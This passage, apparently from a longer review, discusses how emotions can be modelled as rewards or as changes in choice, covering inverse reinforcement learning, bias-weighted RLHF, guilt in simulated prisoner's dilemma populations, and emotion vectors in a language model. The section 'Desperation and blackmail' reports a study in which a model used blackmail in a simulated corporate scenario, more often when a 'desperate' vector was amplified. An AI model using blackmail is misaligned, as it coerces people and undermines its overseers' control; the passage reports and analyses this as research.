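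A good fit to the data does not show that the inferred reward is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that for any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, there is a reward function that fits it. If people do not choose in the way the method assumes, that reward may not be the one they have.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats Armstrong and Mindermann's warning and adds that a wrong assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour can greatly change the results. It also describes attempts to learn about people's errors in tasks where their goal is already known. Researchers could apply this to anger by paying angry people for accurate estimates and measuring how far off the estimates are. The result would be useful in a real quarrel only if people make similar errors there.

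*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with changes in attention. A robot first watches people perform a task and then asks for more demonstrations that focus on particular features. The method assumes that people have the same reward in both sets of demonstrations, but uses separate numbers for how reliably they attended to each feature in each set. An engineer could apply the same method to calm and angry behaviour. This would assume that anger affects how people choose but not what they want, so the robot would misread anyone whose wishes had changed.

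The training of language models raises the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The standard formula is the one for the scenic road, with the same α for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace this constant with a weight that depends on how biased a comparison looks:

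weight = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is another language model's estimate of the probability that a bias affected the person's choice, θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a comparison has a weight of 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known right answers and deliberately labelled many wrong answers as preferred. Before this training, the model gave the right answer 42.4 percent of the time.

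| Share of comparisons favouring the biased answer | Right answers with equal weights | Right answers with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement depended on whether the judging model could identify the bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model identified most reliably, and was at most 1 point for the four it identified at about chance level.

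Horter and colleagues' method is a practical way to model errors as affecting people's choices but not their wishes. But it worked on questions with right answers, and there is no right answer to check against for how much revenge an insulted person should want. If the judging model treated every angry preference as biased, the method would assume without evidence that Elster is right. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. That reply is strong for simple errors of logic but weaker for anger, where the experimental results are mixed.

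### Guilt as a term in an agent's reward

An engineer who builds an agent, instead of observing one, can decide what an emotion does. The simplest design copies the additive model:

total reward = task reward − γ × guilt

Here γ is the cost of each unit of guilt.

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, modelled guilt as a cost in simulated populations. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In one version, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Each agent has a guilt level, which rises by 1 when it does something it counts as wrong, and a threshold at which it must act to reduce the guilt. Each reduction lowers the agent's payoff by γ. Cimpeanu and colleagues compare agents that never reach their threshold with agents that reach it after a single wrong.

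Some guilt-prone agents start to cooperate, while others incur the cost of guilt and continue to defect. Guilt can also be "social", meaning that an agent feels guilty only if its partner does too. Social guilt has an extra cost, because the agent has to find out whether its partner feels guilty.

Suppose c is 1, b is 4, γ is 2 and a game lasts ten rounds. A guilt-prone agent without social guilt defects in the first round, loses 2 from its payoff to guilt, and then cooperates.

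| Pairing | Guilt-prone agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| With another agent of the same kind | 9 × 3 − 2 = 25 | 25 |
| With an agent that always defects and feels no guilt | 9 × (−1) − 2 = −11 | 9 × 4 = 36 |

Two guiltless defectors get 0 each, so guilt benefits agents when they play each other but lets guiltless agents exploit them. Social guilt protects against this, because an agent with social guilt notices that the defector feels no guilt and keeps defecting itself.

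Agents sometimes copy another agent's strategy, and are more likely to do so the more successful that agent is. An agent with a total of f copies one with a total of f′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(f′ − f))). For example, an agent that earns 10 but loses 2 to guilt has a total of 8, and copies an agent with a total of 9 about 73 percent of the time. Without guilt, its total would be 10, and it would copy that agent only about 27 percent of the time.

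Earlier work had found that when every agent interacts with every other, guilt succeeds only if it is social. Cimpeanu and colleagues put their agents on networks, where each interacts only with its neighbours. On these networks, guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs, and cooperation was more common. Even non-social guilt, which is less costly, could survive, because guilty agents formed clusters and mostly interacted with each other.

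Guilt lowers an agent's total payoff in the simulations, but the agents do not weigh it against money as the passer-by does. A fixed rule makes some of them switch to cooperation, and this loss matters only when agents compare their success. The simulations therefore support Hirshleifer and Frank's point that an emotion can survive because of its social benefits. They can't show whether guilt impairs choice, because the rules don't allow it to.

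### Emotion as a change in how an agent chooses

In another kind of design, emotion leaves the rewards alone and changes the way the agent uses them. For example, anger could change α in the formula for noisy choice:

probability of fighting = 1/(1 + e^(−α(value of fighting − value of backing down)))

Here α falls as anger rises. Suppose fighting is worth 40 and backing down is worth 50.

| Agent | Value of fighting | α | How often it fights |
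|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Angry, with anger as a reward for hitting back | 55 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Angry, with anger as a source of randomness | 40 | 0.05 | 38% |

Randomness plays a choice role here because it makes the agent fight more often, although the agent still values backing down more highly. Randomness can also be useful, since reinforcement learning requires some exploration. An agent that always takes the option that looks best may never discover a better one. An emotion that increased exploration when familiar options stopped working could help the agent learn.

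Emotion could also change what the agent attends to. In the earlier example with weak and strong opponents, an agent with no taste for fighting can look first, fight the weak ones and back down from the strong ones, for an average payoff of (70 + 50)/2 = 60. If anger makes it act without looking, it can get at most 50. A fear signal that interrupts other tasks, as Simon proposed, would also redirect attention but could improve the agent's choices.

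Changes in discounting are harder to classify as changes in desires or as mistakes. An angry agent could have a higher k in Evans and colleagues' formula, and so care less about later rewards. A reward of 5 after one period is worth 3.33 when k is 0.5 but only 2.5 when k is 1, so the agent would switch to an immediate reward of 3. By Elster's standard this is a change in desires and not a mistake, unless the agent also fails to foresee that its k will fall again.

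Even the randomness in an agent's choices has several interpretations. Rawat and Rust show that the formula for noisy choice also describes an agent that chooses perfectly but gets an extra reward for being unpredictable. Economists usually interpret the noise as the effect of tastes that an observer cannot see. All these interpretations can give the same probabilities, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's design cannot tell from its choices which one was intended.

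### Agents that only display emotion

An agent can also show emotions that affect neither its rewards nor its choices. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022), Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues studied people who played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against computer characters they believed to be other people. Separate rules determined whether a character cooperated and which facial expression it showed. A "competitive" character, for instance, smiled after exploiting its partner and looked regretful after both had cooperated.

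The character's expressions influenced how people said they felt more than its actions did. People enjoyed cooperating more when the character's expressions seemed cooperative, even if it exploited them, but their decisions depended strongly on what it had done. So an agent's displayed emotion can affect a human partner without affecting the agent's own payoffs or choices.

Language models make this distinction harder to draw because they learn from text about emotional people. Suppose an experimenter tells a model that it is angry and then has it play the ultimatum game. If it rejects more low offers, the prompt may have increased the value it gives to punishing the proposer, or changed how it works out the consequences. But the model may also just be writing what an angry character would probably do. To make progress, the experimenter would have to vary the stakes and ask for the model's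 estimates, as with people.

### Measured preferences in a language model

Researchers can look for emotion in a language model's internal activity as well as in its writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, recorded its activity as it processed the stories, and averaged the activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average for all emotions from each of these averages and called each resulting pattern an emotion vector.

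The model then chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and these choices were used to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Elo scores work much like utilities derived from choices, because the difference between two scores implies how often the model will choose one activity over the other. But the model did not have to give anything up to make these choices, so they do not show how much it would sacrifice for a preferred activity.

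Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74). To test whether the vectors influenced the scores, Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal activity while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would have won half its comparisons with another activity would now win about 77 percent of them with "blissful" added, or 15 percent with "hostile" added.

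The vectors seem to act as payoffs, since they make particular options more or less attractive. Their effect also has a consistent direction, which extra randomness would not produce. But they might instead change how the model interprets the description. A person who fell in love with a house and overlooked the damp would also rate it more highly, but the higher rating would be a mistake. The scores alone do not show which explanation is correct.

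### Desperation and blackmail

Other experiments changed the model's internal activity during a task. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes one set in a simulated corporate scenario where the model could use blackmail. It normally did so 22 percent of the time. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72 percent. Reversing both changes reduced it to 0.

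As in the experiments with film clips, the options stayed the same, so the simplest additive model predicts no change. Randomness alone can't explain the result either, because in a choice between two options it would push the rate towards 50 percent but never past it.

Two explanations remain, one for each side of the dispute. Desperation may have made the model give more weight to the goal at stake, which would be a payoff role. Or it may have made the model overlook alternatives or underestimate the risks of blackmail, which would be a choice role. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from the rate of blackmail alone. They could ask the altered model how likely blackmail is to succeed and compare its estimate with the unaltered model's. They could also check whether the altered model still gathers useful information before acting.

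It is also possible that the model was continuing the story of a desperate character without having any emotion of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character it writes about. They found no lasting emotional state in the assistant. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of users and of people in stories. An emotion in Elster's sense can persist and shape a series of decisions, although Sofroniew and colleagues note that the model could keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier text.

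### What the emotion vectors represent

Armstrong and Mindermann's warning about labels applies here. The pattern is named "desperate" after the stories the researchers requested, so someone has to check what it represents. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with much simpler word vectors, which reflect only which words tend to occur near each other. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. The simple vectors reproduced most of the evidence that emotions can be identified in such stories, although the vectors based on whole stories did somewhat better.

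This weakens one argument for emotion concepts in the model, but it does not explain why adding a vector changes the model's choices. Another test by Sofroniew and colleagues is also harder to explain by neighbouring words. They gave the model a message from someone who felt great after taking a painkiller, and changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was dangerous.

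*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a pattern representing an emotion can affect text because models use such patterns to predict text, so its influence does not show that the model has the emotion. Better evidence would be a state that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, perhaps one that builds up when the model's attempts at a task fail and then changes what it tries next.

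None of this settles whether a language model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their findings do not imply that it does. In the simulated populations, the cost of guilt is a number that lowers an agent's score. In the language model, a "hostile" vector makes the model less likely to choose an activity. In Kahneman and colleagues' terms, these results concern decision utility and leave open whether the agents have any experienced utility.
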